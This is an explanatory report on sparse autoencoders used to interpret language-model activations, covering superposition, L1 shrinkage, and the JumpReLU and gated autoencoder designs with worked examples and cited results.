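# Sparse autoencoders with thresholded activations

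## What does a sparse autoencoder do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to make the internal workings of a larger one readable. It takes the vector of numbers that the larger network computes at some layer and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which may hold thousands or millions of them. Researchers hope that each direction represents one thing a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a legal citation. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

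Much of an SAE's behaviour depends on the rule that determines which directions are active for a given input. The first SAEs for language models used a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Later designs give each direction its own threshold or fix the number of directions that may be active at once.

### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, called the activation, for each token at each layer. Every layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the residual stream has 512 numbers per token.

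The individual numbers in an activation are often hard to interpret. Where a layer applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, researchers call the entries neurons, and they can collect the texts on which a neuron is high and look for what those texts share. This sometimes works, but often the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the residual stream, there is even less reason to interpret entries one at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could transform the whole space of word embeddings and undo the transformation in the weights that follow, which would give quite different axes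 without changing the model's output.

The alternative is to look for directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each concept as a direction, and that an activation is approximately the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. In symbols, for an input s:

x(s) ≈ ρ₁(s) w₁ + ρ₂(s) w₂ + … + ρ_d(s) w_d

Here x(s) is the activation, ρⱼ(s) is the strength of concept j in the input and wⱼ is its direction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation we might expect to be a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". In this report, *feature* means a concept or direction of this kind that the studied network itself represents. A feature's strength may be a very complicated function of the text, since only the step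 from strength to activation has to be linear.

One argument for the hypothesis is that most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in a single step if that feature lies along a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) collects studies that provide more direct evidence. In these studies, a single direction predicts sentiment, gender, truthfulness or refusal, and pushing the activation along that direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. But the paper calls the strong claim that *all* features are linear and disentangled "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. An SAE therefore starts from an approximation, and the support for it comes from the particular features that researchers chose to look for.

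### Superposition

A 512-dimensional activation has room for only 512 features if their directions must all be perpendicular, which seems far too few for a language model. But the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space of n dimensions grows exponentially with n. In superposition, the network uses such overlapping directions to store more features than it has dimensions. The overlap causes interference, which means that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present.

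Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and the ReLU can filter out much of the interference that remains.

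*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example of how much depends on that filter. Suppose two independent features each take the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a network stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU applied to h recovers f₁, and a ReLU applied to −h recovers f₂, except when both features are present and cancel. This readout captures a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear readout captures exactly half, however rare the features are. In larger spaces, however, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of storable features can be exponential in the number of neurons even if a linear readout must recover each one.

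When there are more features than neurons, at least some neurons have to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features. This was the main reason for thinking that single neurons are hard to interpret, though some researchers now argue that they are easier to interpret than this suggests. However, neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two features each lie along a different neuron, rotating both features by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic, even though the features are still perpendicular.

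Bricken and colleagues give a further reason why polysemantic neurons can appear without superposition. A network might have one on-off neuron to represent four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A, B, C and D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so the ambiguous neuron gives better predictions. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build readable networks by forcing activations to be sparse during training, in some runs down to a single active neuron, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They concluded that it was better to leave the network unchanged and decompose its activations after training.

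### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE decomposes an activation x in two steps. The encoder turns x, with n entries, into a much longer vector f, with M entries, most of them zero. The decoder turns f back into an approximation of x.

π = W x + b

f = σ(π)

x̂ = D f + c

W is the matrix of encoder weights and b the vector of encoder biases. Their output π holds the pre-activations, one per latent. The activation function σ is the ReLU or one of its replacements, and it determines which entries survive. (The terminology is unfortunate: the *activation* is the vector x from the studied network, while the *activation function* is a component of the SAE.) The vector f is the code. D is the decoder matrix, and its columns d₁, …, d_M are the dictionary. The decoder bias c is a fixed offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Written out, the decoder computes

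x̂ = c + f₁ d₁ + f₂ d₂ + … + f_M d_M

which has the same form as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis.

A latent is one unit of the code, together with its row of encoder weights and its direction in the dictionary. Many papers, including most of the early ones, call latents "features". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso distinguish the two terms, which is useful because whether a latent matches a feature of the studied network has to be tested.

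The design varies slightly between papers. Bricken and colleagues subtract c from x before encoding it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses a single matrix for encoding and decoding, so W is the transpose of D. Dictionary sizes vary widely. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

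The encoder's task is harder than the decoder's because it must recover a long vector (the code) from a short one (the activation). This is impossible in general, since many codes give the same activation. It becomes possible when the code is sparse, but finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. The encoder instead makes a quick estimate with one matrix multiplication and one simple nonlinear function. Bricken and colleagues saw this weakness as partly an advantage, because a stronger algorithm might extract features that the language model cannot read from its own activations, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers.

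Training adjusts W, b, D and c, plus any parameters of σ, to make a loss small on average over a large sample of activations (8 billion of them in the case of Bricken and colleagues). Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the general form that covers most designs:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f) + L_aux

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) measures how far the code is from sparse, and the coefficient λ sets its weight. S(f) may be the number of active latents (L0) or the sum of their strengths (the L1 penalty). Designs that directly limit the number of active latents omit this term. L_aux stands for optional auxiliary terms that help train parts of the SAE that would otherwise receive no useful gradient.

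The loss doesn't refer to human concepts or to what the language model later does with the activation, so the model's behaviour can serve as an independent check. Bricken and colleagues ran this check on a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When they removed the latent's contribution from the activation, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. The neuron that behaved most like the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second language model, trained from a different random start, yielded a latent whose strength correlated with the first's at 0.91. This is good evidence that this one latent corresponds to something real, but weaker evidence about latents in general, because Bricken and colleagues picked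 their detailed cases for being easy to analyse.

### A worked example

Take activations with three entries and an SAE with five latents. To keep the arithmetic short, let both biases be zero, let the encoder use the dictionary directions as its weights, and let σ be a ReLU. Each direction has length 1. For the activation x = (2, 0.5, 1), each pre-activation is the inner product of x with the latent's direction:

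| Latent | Direction | Pre-activation | Strength in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | (0, 0, −1) | −1.0 | 0 |

The code is (2, 0, 0, 1, 0), with two active latents. The decoder returns 2·(1, 0, 0) + 1·(0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 1). The error is (0, 0.5, 0). Its squared length is 0.25, just under 5% of the squared length of x, which is 5.25.

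The code (2.375, 0.625, 0, 1, 0) reconstructs x exactly, but it needs three active latents. With a penalty of λ per active latent, the two-latent code has a loss of 0.25 + 2λ and the exact one 3λ, so the sparser code has the lower loss when λ exceeds 0.25. It is also the better description if the 0.5 it leaves out was noise, but if latent 2 stands for a feature that was weakly present, the SAE has missed that feature.

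Interference occurs when two overlapping features are active together. Suppose the network adds directions 1 and 2, each with strength 1, which gives the activation (0.4, 0.8, 0). The directions point partly against each other, with an inner product of −0.6, so both pre-activations are 0.4. The SAE detects the right two features but estimates their strengths as 0.4 instead of 1. A trained encoder has its own weights and biases, which can correct some of this error, but no single setting suits every combination of features.

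### Measuring an autoencoder

SAE papers usually report one number for sparsity and one or two for fidelity. The sparsity number is mean L0, the average count of active latents per token. A low L0 means a person has few latents to look at for each token.

The simplest measure of fidelity is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the mean squared error of the reconstruction divided by the mean squared error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than guessing the average. Gao and colleagues call this ratio normalised mean squared error.

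The ratio depends only on the size of the errors, but a small error along a direction that later layers rely on can worsen the model's predictions more than a large error elsewhere. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use the rise in the language model's own loss, called delta LM loss, as their main measure. They run the model on text, replace the real activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and record how much worse the next-token predictions become.

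Some papers turn this rise into a percentage, "loss recovered", where 0% means the loss rises as much as it does when the activation is set to zero. Gao and colleagues explain that these percentages make reconstructions look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference. Their 16-million-latent SAE scores 98.2%, but substituting its reconstructions into GPT-4 raises the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

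Sparsity trades off against fidelity, so researchers can't judge an SAE design well from a single SAE. They train several SAEs of the same design at different sparsity levels and plot fidelity against mean L0, which gives the design's sparsity-fidelity curve.

Neither number measures how much of the dictionary is in use. A dead latent is one that never or almost never becomes active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues count a latent as dead if it is active on fewer than one in 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues do so if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. In a ReLU SAE, a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input always outputs zero and receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it stays as it is. In large SAEs, Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of latents dead when they took no countermeasures, with substantially worse reconstruction error and much wasted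 computation. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the dead units' encoder weights to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents in their largest SAE to 7% by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss.

### From images to language models

The underlying idea comes from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place and angle. They described small patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of basis functions, and searched for functions that kept the squared error low while concentrating the weight on a few of them. One of the three sparsity costs they tried was the absolute value, now called the L1 penalty. Most of the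 192 functions they learned were localised and oriented, much like the cells' responses. Principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance, does not produce such functions. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused on codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, which is the case that matters for superposition. The main difference from an SAE is that Olshausen and Field solved a new optimisation problem to encode each image, whereas an SAE's encoder computes the code in one pass.

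By 2021, Yun and colleagues were applying sparse dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model. Sharkey and colleagues then showed that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty can recover known features from data built to contain them. Cunningham and colleagues applied that method to two Pythia models in September 2023. To score each latent, they had a language model describe it in words and then use the description to predict the latent's strength on other text. Latents scored higher on average than neurons and than directions from standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. A month later, Bricken and colleagues published a much more detailed study of a single one-layer model. Both groups used a ReLU with an L1 penalty, which makes codes sparse but also reduces the strengths of the latents that remain active.

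## Why is a ReLU with an L1 penalty not enough?

The most direct way to make an SAE's code sparse would be to penalise L0 itself. Early SAEs used the L1 penalty instead because gradient descent can't minimise a count. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight moved very slightly. If such a move takes a latent's strength from 2 to 1.999, the latent is still active, so L0 stays the same and its derivative is zero. L0 changes only when a pre-activation crosses zero, where it jumps by one and has no derivative. A ReLU SAE with an L0 penalty would therefore get the same gradients as one with no penalty.

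The L1 penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M), has a slope that gradient descent can use. It pushes every active latent down at the same rate λ, whether its strength is 5 or 0.05, so weak latents can go all the way to zero. A penalty on the squared strengths would leave many small strengths above zero, because its slope shrinks as a strength approaches zero.

L1 only loosely approximates L0. One latent with a strength of 4 adds as much to the L1 penalty as ten latents with strengths of 0.4. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, Conerly and colleagues mention cases in which they trained an SAE for twice as long with half as many latents. The reconstruction error and the L1 penalty changed by less than 1%, while L0 fell by 30%.

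### The scaling loophole

An SAE can also lower its L1 penalty without making its code any sparser. Only the product of a strength fᵢ and its decoder column dᵢ affects the reconstruction. If training halves a latent's encoder weights and bias and doubles its decoder column, a contribution of 2 · d becomes 1 · 2d. The reconstruction and the set of active latents stay the same, but the latent's L1 penalty halves. Nothing prevents training from repeating this until the penalty is close to zero and no longer affects sparsity.

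Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by forcing every decoder column to have length 1. The alternative, which Anthropic adopted in April 2024, leaves the lengths free and weights each strength by the length of its column:

S(f) = f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_M‖d_M‖

Halving fᵢ and doubling dᵢ now leaves the penalty unchanged. Conerly and colleagues believed this was the most important change they had made to their training since *Towards Monosemanticity*. Fewer than 1% of their latents were dead at the end of training, and they no longer needed to reset dead ones. However, they had also changed other things, including the initial weights, and had not tested each change separately. For analysis, they rescaled the finished SAE so that its columns had length 1, without changing its output.

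Either repair makes the L1 penalty meaningful, but both leave its main side effect in place.

### Shrinkage

Consider a single latent whose decoder direction d has length 1, and an activation x = a d, so that the feature's true strength is a. If the latent's strength is f, the reconstruction is f d and the squared error is (a − f)². The loss is

L(f) = (a − f)² + λf, with f ≥ 0

Its derivative is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at

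f = a − λ/2

If a is smaller than λ/2, the loss already rises from f = 0 upwards, so the best strength is zero.

With a = 2 and λ = 0.5, the latent's strength is f = 1.75. The accurate value, f = 2, has no error but a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 1. The value 1.75 has an error of 0.0625 and a penalty of 0.875, for a total loss of 0.9375. The inaccurate value has the lower loss, even though exactly one latent is active in both cases. This systematic underestimation is called shrinkage.

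The formula subtracts the same amount from every strength, so weak features lose the largest share:

| True strength | Strength in the code (λ = 0.5) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100% |

A penalty of λ per active latent would not cause this shrinkage. The loss for an active latent would be (a − f)² + λ, which is smallest when f = a, and the latent would switch off only if a² were below λ. With λ = 0.5, a true strength of 2 would come out as 2. *AbsTopK* (2025) generalizes this by matching the ReLU to an L1 penalty and the later thresholded and TopK functions to an L0 penalty.

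When features overlap, the penalty no longer subtracts the same amount from all of them. If two active latents have directions with inner product r and the code is free to take its best values, each latent shrinks by λ/(2(1 + r)) instead of λ/2. In the earlier example of interference, r was −0.6. With λ = 0.5, both latents would shrink by 0.625, and true strengths of 1 would come out as 0.375. They shrink more because their directions partly cancel, so lowering both strengths together does less damage to the reconstruction.

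Shrinkage gets worse as the code gets sparser, because making an L1 SAE sparser means raising λ. When Anthropic raised λ from 2 to 10 on the residual stream of a four-layer model, L0 fell from 82 to 9 and the normalised error rose from 0.10 to 0.25. Some of that increase comes from using fewer latents, but the larger λ also subtracts more from the activations of those that remain.

### False positives

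A ReLU causes a related problem even without a penalty. Because of interference, a latent's pre-activation can be above zero when its feature is absent. Suppose it reaches 0.4 in such cases and is 2 when the feature is present at a strength of 2. A plain ReLU lets every positive value through, so the latent is often active when it shouldn't be. Each of these false positives is weak, but it still adds 1 to L0. If 1% of 10,000 latents are wrongly active on a token, that adds 100 to L0.

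Training can remove the false positives by lowering the encoder bias by 0.4. The highest pre-activation without the feature is then 0, but a feature with a true strength of 2 is recorded as 1.6. Either the latent is active too often, which harms sparsity, or its strengths are too low, which harms fidelity. *Jumping Ahead* uses this dilemma to motivate a different activation function.

Larger encoder weights can exactly correct the lowered values only for a feature that always has the same strength. Multiplying by 1.25 turns 1.6 back into 2, but a true value of 1 becomes 0.75 and a true value of 3 becomes 3.25. The bias of a ReLU latent determines both when the latent becomes active and how much the encoder subtracts from it. The later designs separate these two effects with a gate or a threshold.

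### Wright and Sharkey's measurements

Statisticians knew about shrinkage long before SAEs. The Lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty, is short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, drew the parallel between the Lasso and SAEs, measured shrinkage in a language model and tried to correct it.

They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the residual stream at each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. Their loss divides the squared error by the dimension n of the activation, which changes the predicted subtraction from λ/2 to λn/2. With n = 512 and λ = 0.002, the predicted subtraction is about 0.51. They checked for shrinkage by comparing the length of each reconstruction with the length of the original activation. The average ratio was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last.

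This ratio overstates shrinkage somewhat. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, show that an imperfect reconstruction is shorter than the original on average even if nothing has shrunk it. An SAE that misses some features leaves out their contribution to the length. For reconstructions with no bias in their overall scale, the mean squared lengths satisfy

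E‖x̂‖² = E‖x‖² − E‖x − x̂‖²

If the error is 19% of the squared length of x, the reconstruction should have about 90% of the original length even without shrinkage. They therefore measure shrinkage with γ, the number by which all reconstructions should be divided to minimize the squared error. An unbiased SAE has γ = 1, and the single latent that gives 1.75 for a true 2 has γ = 0.875. In their own L1 SAEs, trained on a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, γ was below 1, and in the one-layer model it fell further as λ rose. So the shrinkage is real, although part of the shortfall in Pythia-70M probably has another cause.

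Wright and Sharkey corrected their SAEs after training by giving each latent a scaling factor between the encoder and the decoder, removing the sparsity penalty, and training selected parts of the SAE on another pass through 100 million tokens. Statisticians sometimes take a similar approach with the Lasso, using the penalty to select variables and then refitting without it. When Wright and Sharkey let the encoder change too, the codes became far less sparse. They therefore kept the encoder frozen, which guaranteed that the same latents were active as before.

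They judged the result by reconstruction error and by perplexity, the exponential of the language model's loss. The "perplexity gap" is the rise in perplexity when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| Parts trained | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, with the penalty (control) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scaling factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scaling factors and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
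| Scaling factors and whole decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The scaling factors alone don't change the dictionary's directions or which latents are active, so a researcher could apply them without reinterpreting the latents. But even retraining the whole decoder left most of the damage to the language model.

The formula predicts that every latent should need the same amount added back, however strong or frequent it is. Wright and Sharkey tested this against the learned corrections on layer 5. Weaker latents did get proportionally larger corrections, and the absolute amount added was almost uncorrelated with strength (−0.08). However, the amount added had a correlation of 0.57 with the logarithm of how often the latent was active. They considered whether noise from interference might explain this, but they expected such noise to affect rare latents most, and a frozen encoder could not have corrected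 for it anyway. The formula seems to describe the effect of strength fairly well, but the effect of frequency remains unexplained.

### How much of the error is shrinkage?

Correcting for shrinkage closes only part of the reconstruction gap between ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest pre-activations and have no L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues tested this by keeping the same latents active and the decoder fixed, then searching for the activation strengths that gave the smallest error. The strengths tended to go up in ReLU SAEs, while in TopK SAEs the changes were smaller and went up about as often as down. This is good evidence that the L1 penalty causes the shrinkage.

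*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the test on a toy network that stores 22 features in 8 dimensions. With about four active latents, the search raised the L1 SAE's strengths by 22.5% on average and removed 91.2% of its squared error. It changed the TopK SAE's average strength by only 0.05%, yet removed 64.8% of that SAE's error. The upward shift in strengths is therefore better evidence of shrinkage than a large fall in error, which isn't enough on its own because an encoder also makes mistakes that have no consistent direction.

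In their paper on gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an L1 SAE trained on the one-layer model and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's strength. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement they got from training a gated SAE from the start. They concluded that the L1 penalty also leads to worse encoder and decoder directions, which later rescaling cannot fix.

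A further experiment in the same paper suggests that the L1 penalty harms the dictionary less than the encoder. The experiment replaced the encoders with a slower search algorithm that finds a sparse code for each activation. The best L1 dictionary then did about as well as the best gated one, but it came from an SAE trained with about 99 active latents per token, compared with about 20 for the gated one. An L1 SAE can apparently learn a good dictionary if the penalty is weak, but its own encoder then produces much less sparse codes.

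### L1 after 2024

The L1 penalty was standard for only a short time. In April 2024 Anthropic was still using it, but listed shrinkage among the things to improve. By January 2025 its researchers were training SAEs with a learned threshold for each latent (Conerly, Cunningham et al., 2025). L1 SAEs are now used mainly as a baseline for newer designs.

L1 SAEs still do reasonably well on some measures. For the paper on gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan et al. and their colleagues rated 342 latents from two language models, mostly without knowing which design each came from. On a scale from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable), gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than L1 latents, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. This difference is too small to establish that either design is more interpretable. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used synthetic data where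 the true features are known. They found that L1 SAEs matched the features' directions better than any other design tested when the features' strengths varied widely.

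## How does a threshold separate detecting a feature from measuring it?

The JumpReLU function separates the two effects of a ReLU latent's bias by adding a second number, the threshold θ:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z · H(z − θ)

JumpReLU outputs z·H(z − θ), where z is the pre-activation, θ is the threshold, and H is the Heaviside step function, which equals 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. A pre-activation at or below θ becomes 0, and a larger one passes through unchanged. As z rises past the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to θ. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues give each latent in their JumpReLU SAEs its own positive threshold, so a dictionary of M latents needs M extra parameters.

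Take the earlier latent whose pre-activation can reach 0.4 when its feature is absent. A threshold of 0.4 removes these false positives and still gives a strength of 2 for a feature with a true strength of 2:

| Case | Pre-activation | ReLU | ReLU with bias lowered by 0.4 | JumpReLU with θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent, interference only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature present at strength 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
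| Feature present at strength 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Feature present at strength 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold's drawback appears in the last row, where a feature present at a strength of only 0.3 looks the same as interference, so the threshold removes both.

The last two columns have zeros in the same places. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write JumpReLU in a form that explains why:

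JumpReLU_θ(z) = ReLU(z − θ) + θ · H(z − θ)

A JumpReLU latent with threshold θ outputs the same value as a ReLU latent with its bias lowered by θ, plus θ whenever the latent is active. So for given encoder weights, it can't detect anything that a ReLU latent with a lower bias would miss. Both are active on a half-space, all the activations on one side of a flat boundary, so neither can isolate a feature that no flat boundary separates from everything else. The threshold helps because training can move the boundary to wherever detection works best without making the measured strengths less accurate.

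### Where the function came from

The idea is ten years older than its use on language models. Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, noticed that autoencoders trained on images tended to learn large negative biases. They argued that a negative bias helps select which units take part in a reconstruction but distorts how much each unit contributes. They therefore multiplied a linear response by a separate on-off selection. The resulting unit, which is JumpReLU without a bias, has weights w and outputs w·x if w·x exceeds θ and 0 otherwise.

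Konda and colleagues used the same fixed threshold for every unit, 1.0 in most experiments, and no sparsity penalty. After training they dropped the threshold and kept a plain ReLU, because they wanted inputs for an image classifier and thought that sparsity could harm classification. An SAE has to keep its threshold because researchers want to read the sparse code. The neural network library Keras includes the thresholded activation as its *ThresholdedReLU* layer, with a default threshold of 1.0.

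Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, introduced the current name for a different purpose, which was to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, images altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. They took classifiers already trained with ReLUs and raised the threshold above zero without retraining, so that small disturbances would be less likely to pass from one layer to the next. In one test on a classifier that already had some training against attacks, accuracy under attack rose from 60% to 70%. However, the attacker in that test did not know about the threshold, and raising the threshold also reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images.

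In 2024, Glen Taggart's *ProLU* brought the function to SAEs to avoid the errors in strength that a ReLU latent's bias causes. Someone who had co-written the zero-bias paper later commented that its activation function was almost the same. Taggart agreed, but said that ProLU was still new in giving each latent its own threshold and in using artificial gradients to learn it. ProLU kept the L1 penalty, which still favored underestimating strengths.

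### The gated autoencoder

At about the same time, Rajamanoharan and colleagues arrived at nearly the same function by a different route. Their gated SAE has two encoder paths. The gate path decides whether each latent is active, and the magnitude path computes its strength. With c as the decoder bias, the encoder works as follows:

1. The gate path computes π_gate = W_gate (x − c) + b_gate.
2. The magnitude path computes m = ReLU(W_mag (x − c) + b_mag).
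3. The strength of latent i in the code is mᵢ if its gate pre-activation is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Two full encoders would increase the SAE's parameters by about 50%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by making each row of W_mag a rescaled copy of the same row of W_gate:

row i of W_mag = exp(rᵢ) × row i of W_gate

The numbers rᵢ form a learned rescaling vector, and the exponential keeps every scale positive. The two paths therefore use the same direction for each feature, but their scales and biases can differ. This adds only 2M parameters to an ordinary SAE with M latents.

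The loss has three terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ ReLU(π_gate,i) + ‖x − x̂_aux‖²

The main reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², trains the decoder and the magnitude path. It can't train the gate's bias, because the on-off step has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate pre-activations, so it doesn't act on the strengths in the code. On its own, this penalty would close every gate. The auxiliary error counteracts it. This error is computed from a second reconstruction, x̂_aux, which the decoder produces from ReLU(π_gate) instead of the code. Keeping the error low requires a latent's gate pre-activation to be positive on inputs where that latent is useful.

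The penalty and the auxiliary error together have the same form as the loss of an ordinary L1 SAE, so the gate pre-activations shrink too. For a single latent with λ = 0.5, as in the earlier calculation, the best gate pre-activation is 1.75 if the feature's true strength is 2. Because 1.75 is positive, the gate turns the latent on, but the latent's strength comes from the magnitude path, which can learn the correct value of 2. If the true strength is 0.2, the gate pre-activation is −0.05 and the latent stays off.

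The auxiliary reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which means that the auxiliary error sends no gradient to the decoder weights. Otherwise the shrunken gate values would influence the dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this and the other design choices on a one-layer language model:

| Change to the gated SAE | Effect on reconstruction at equal sparsity |
|---|---|
| Let the auxiliary error train the decoder | Worse |
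| Remove the rescaling vector | Slightly worse |
| Give the two paths separate weights | No better, and slightly worse if anything |

The last result suggests that a feature's presence and its strength can be read along the same direction, at least in that model.

In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) removed the auxiliary error from a version of the design whose latents can also take negative values. Without it, 98% of the latents died and the SAE recovered only 27% of the language model's loss.

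### Why a gate with tied weights is a threshold

The tied weights make the two-path encoder equivalent to a single encoder with a JumpReLU. Consider one latent, leave out the decoder bias, and write ρ for exp(r). The magnitude path computes

z = ρ w_gate·x + b_mag

before its ReLU. The gate is open when w_gate·x + b_gate > 0. Multiplying by ρ, which is positive, doesn't change this condition:

ρ w_gate·x + ρ b_gate > 0

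Since ρ w_gate·x equals z − b_mag, the gate is open exactly when

z > b_mag − ρ b_gate

The right-hand side is fixed for each latent and serves as the threshold θ. The latent outputs z when z exceeds θ and 0 otherwise, which is JumpReLU. If θ is negative, the ReLU in the magnitude path still sets negative z to 0, so the latent is an ordinary ReLU latent. In the example with λ = 0.5, the gate can reach its best values with w_gate equal to the feature's direction and b_gate = −0.25. With ρ = 1 and b_mag = 0, the threshold is 0.25.

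If the gate and magnitude paths had separate weights, the gate's boundary might not be perpendicular to the direction the magnitude path measures, and then no threshold on z would reproduce that boundary.

A gated SAE with tied weights and a JumpReLU SAE can therefore compute the same codes, and differ only in how they are trained. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues dropped the second path and the auxiliary error, penalised L0 directly and trained the thresholds with an estimated gradient. Training no longer had to run the decoder twice, and the resulting SAEs reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs at the same sparsity.

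### Results for gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated SAEs with L1 SAEs on three language models: the one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In the two larger models, they used the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers, at five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma.

A training step for a gated SAE takes 50% more computation than one for an L1 SAE of the same width, because the decoder runs twice. "Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" therefore compares gated SAEs with L1 SAEs that have 50% more latents. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, the gated SAEs had about 131,000 latents and the L1 SAEs about 197,000. The extra width makes the comparison harder for the gated SAEs, since a wider SAE usually reconstructs better.

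The gated SAEs still had the better sparsity-fidelity curve at every site in Pythia-2.8B and at all but one of the residual-stream and MLP sites in Gemma-7B. At many sites they needed about half as many active latents for the same fidelity. Their shrinkage measure γ was close to 1, the unbiased value, in the one-layer model and in Pythia.

Weakly active latents count in full towards L0, and L1 SAEs tend to have many of them, so halving L0 doesn't necessarily mean that the gated code contains half as many meaningful parts. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought it plausible that removing these latents from a trained L1 SAE could easily close some of the gap. This would be the kind of retrofit that Erichson and colleagues applied to image classifiers. It could not close the whole gap if the gated SAEs also learn better encoder directions, as the tests with rescaled L1 SAEs suggest.

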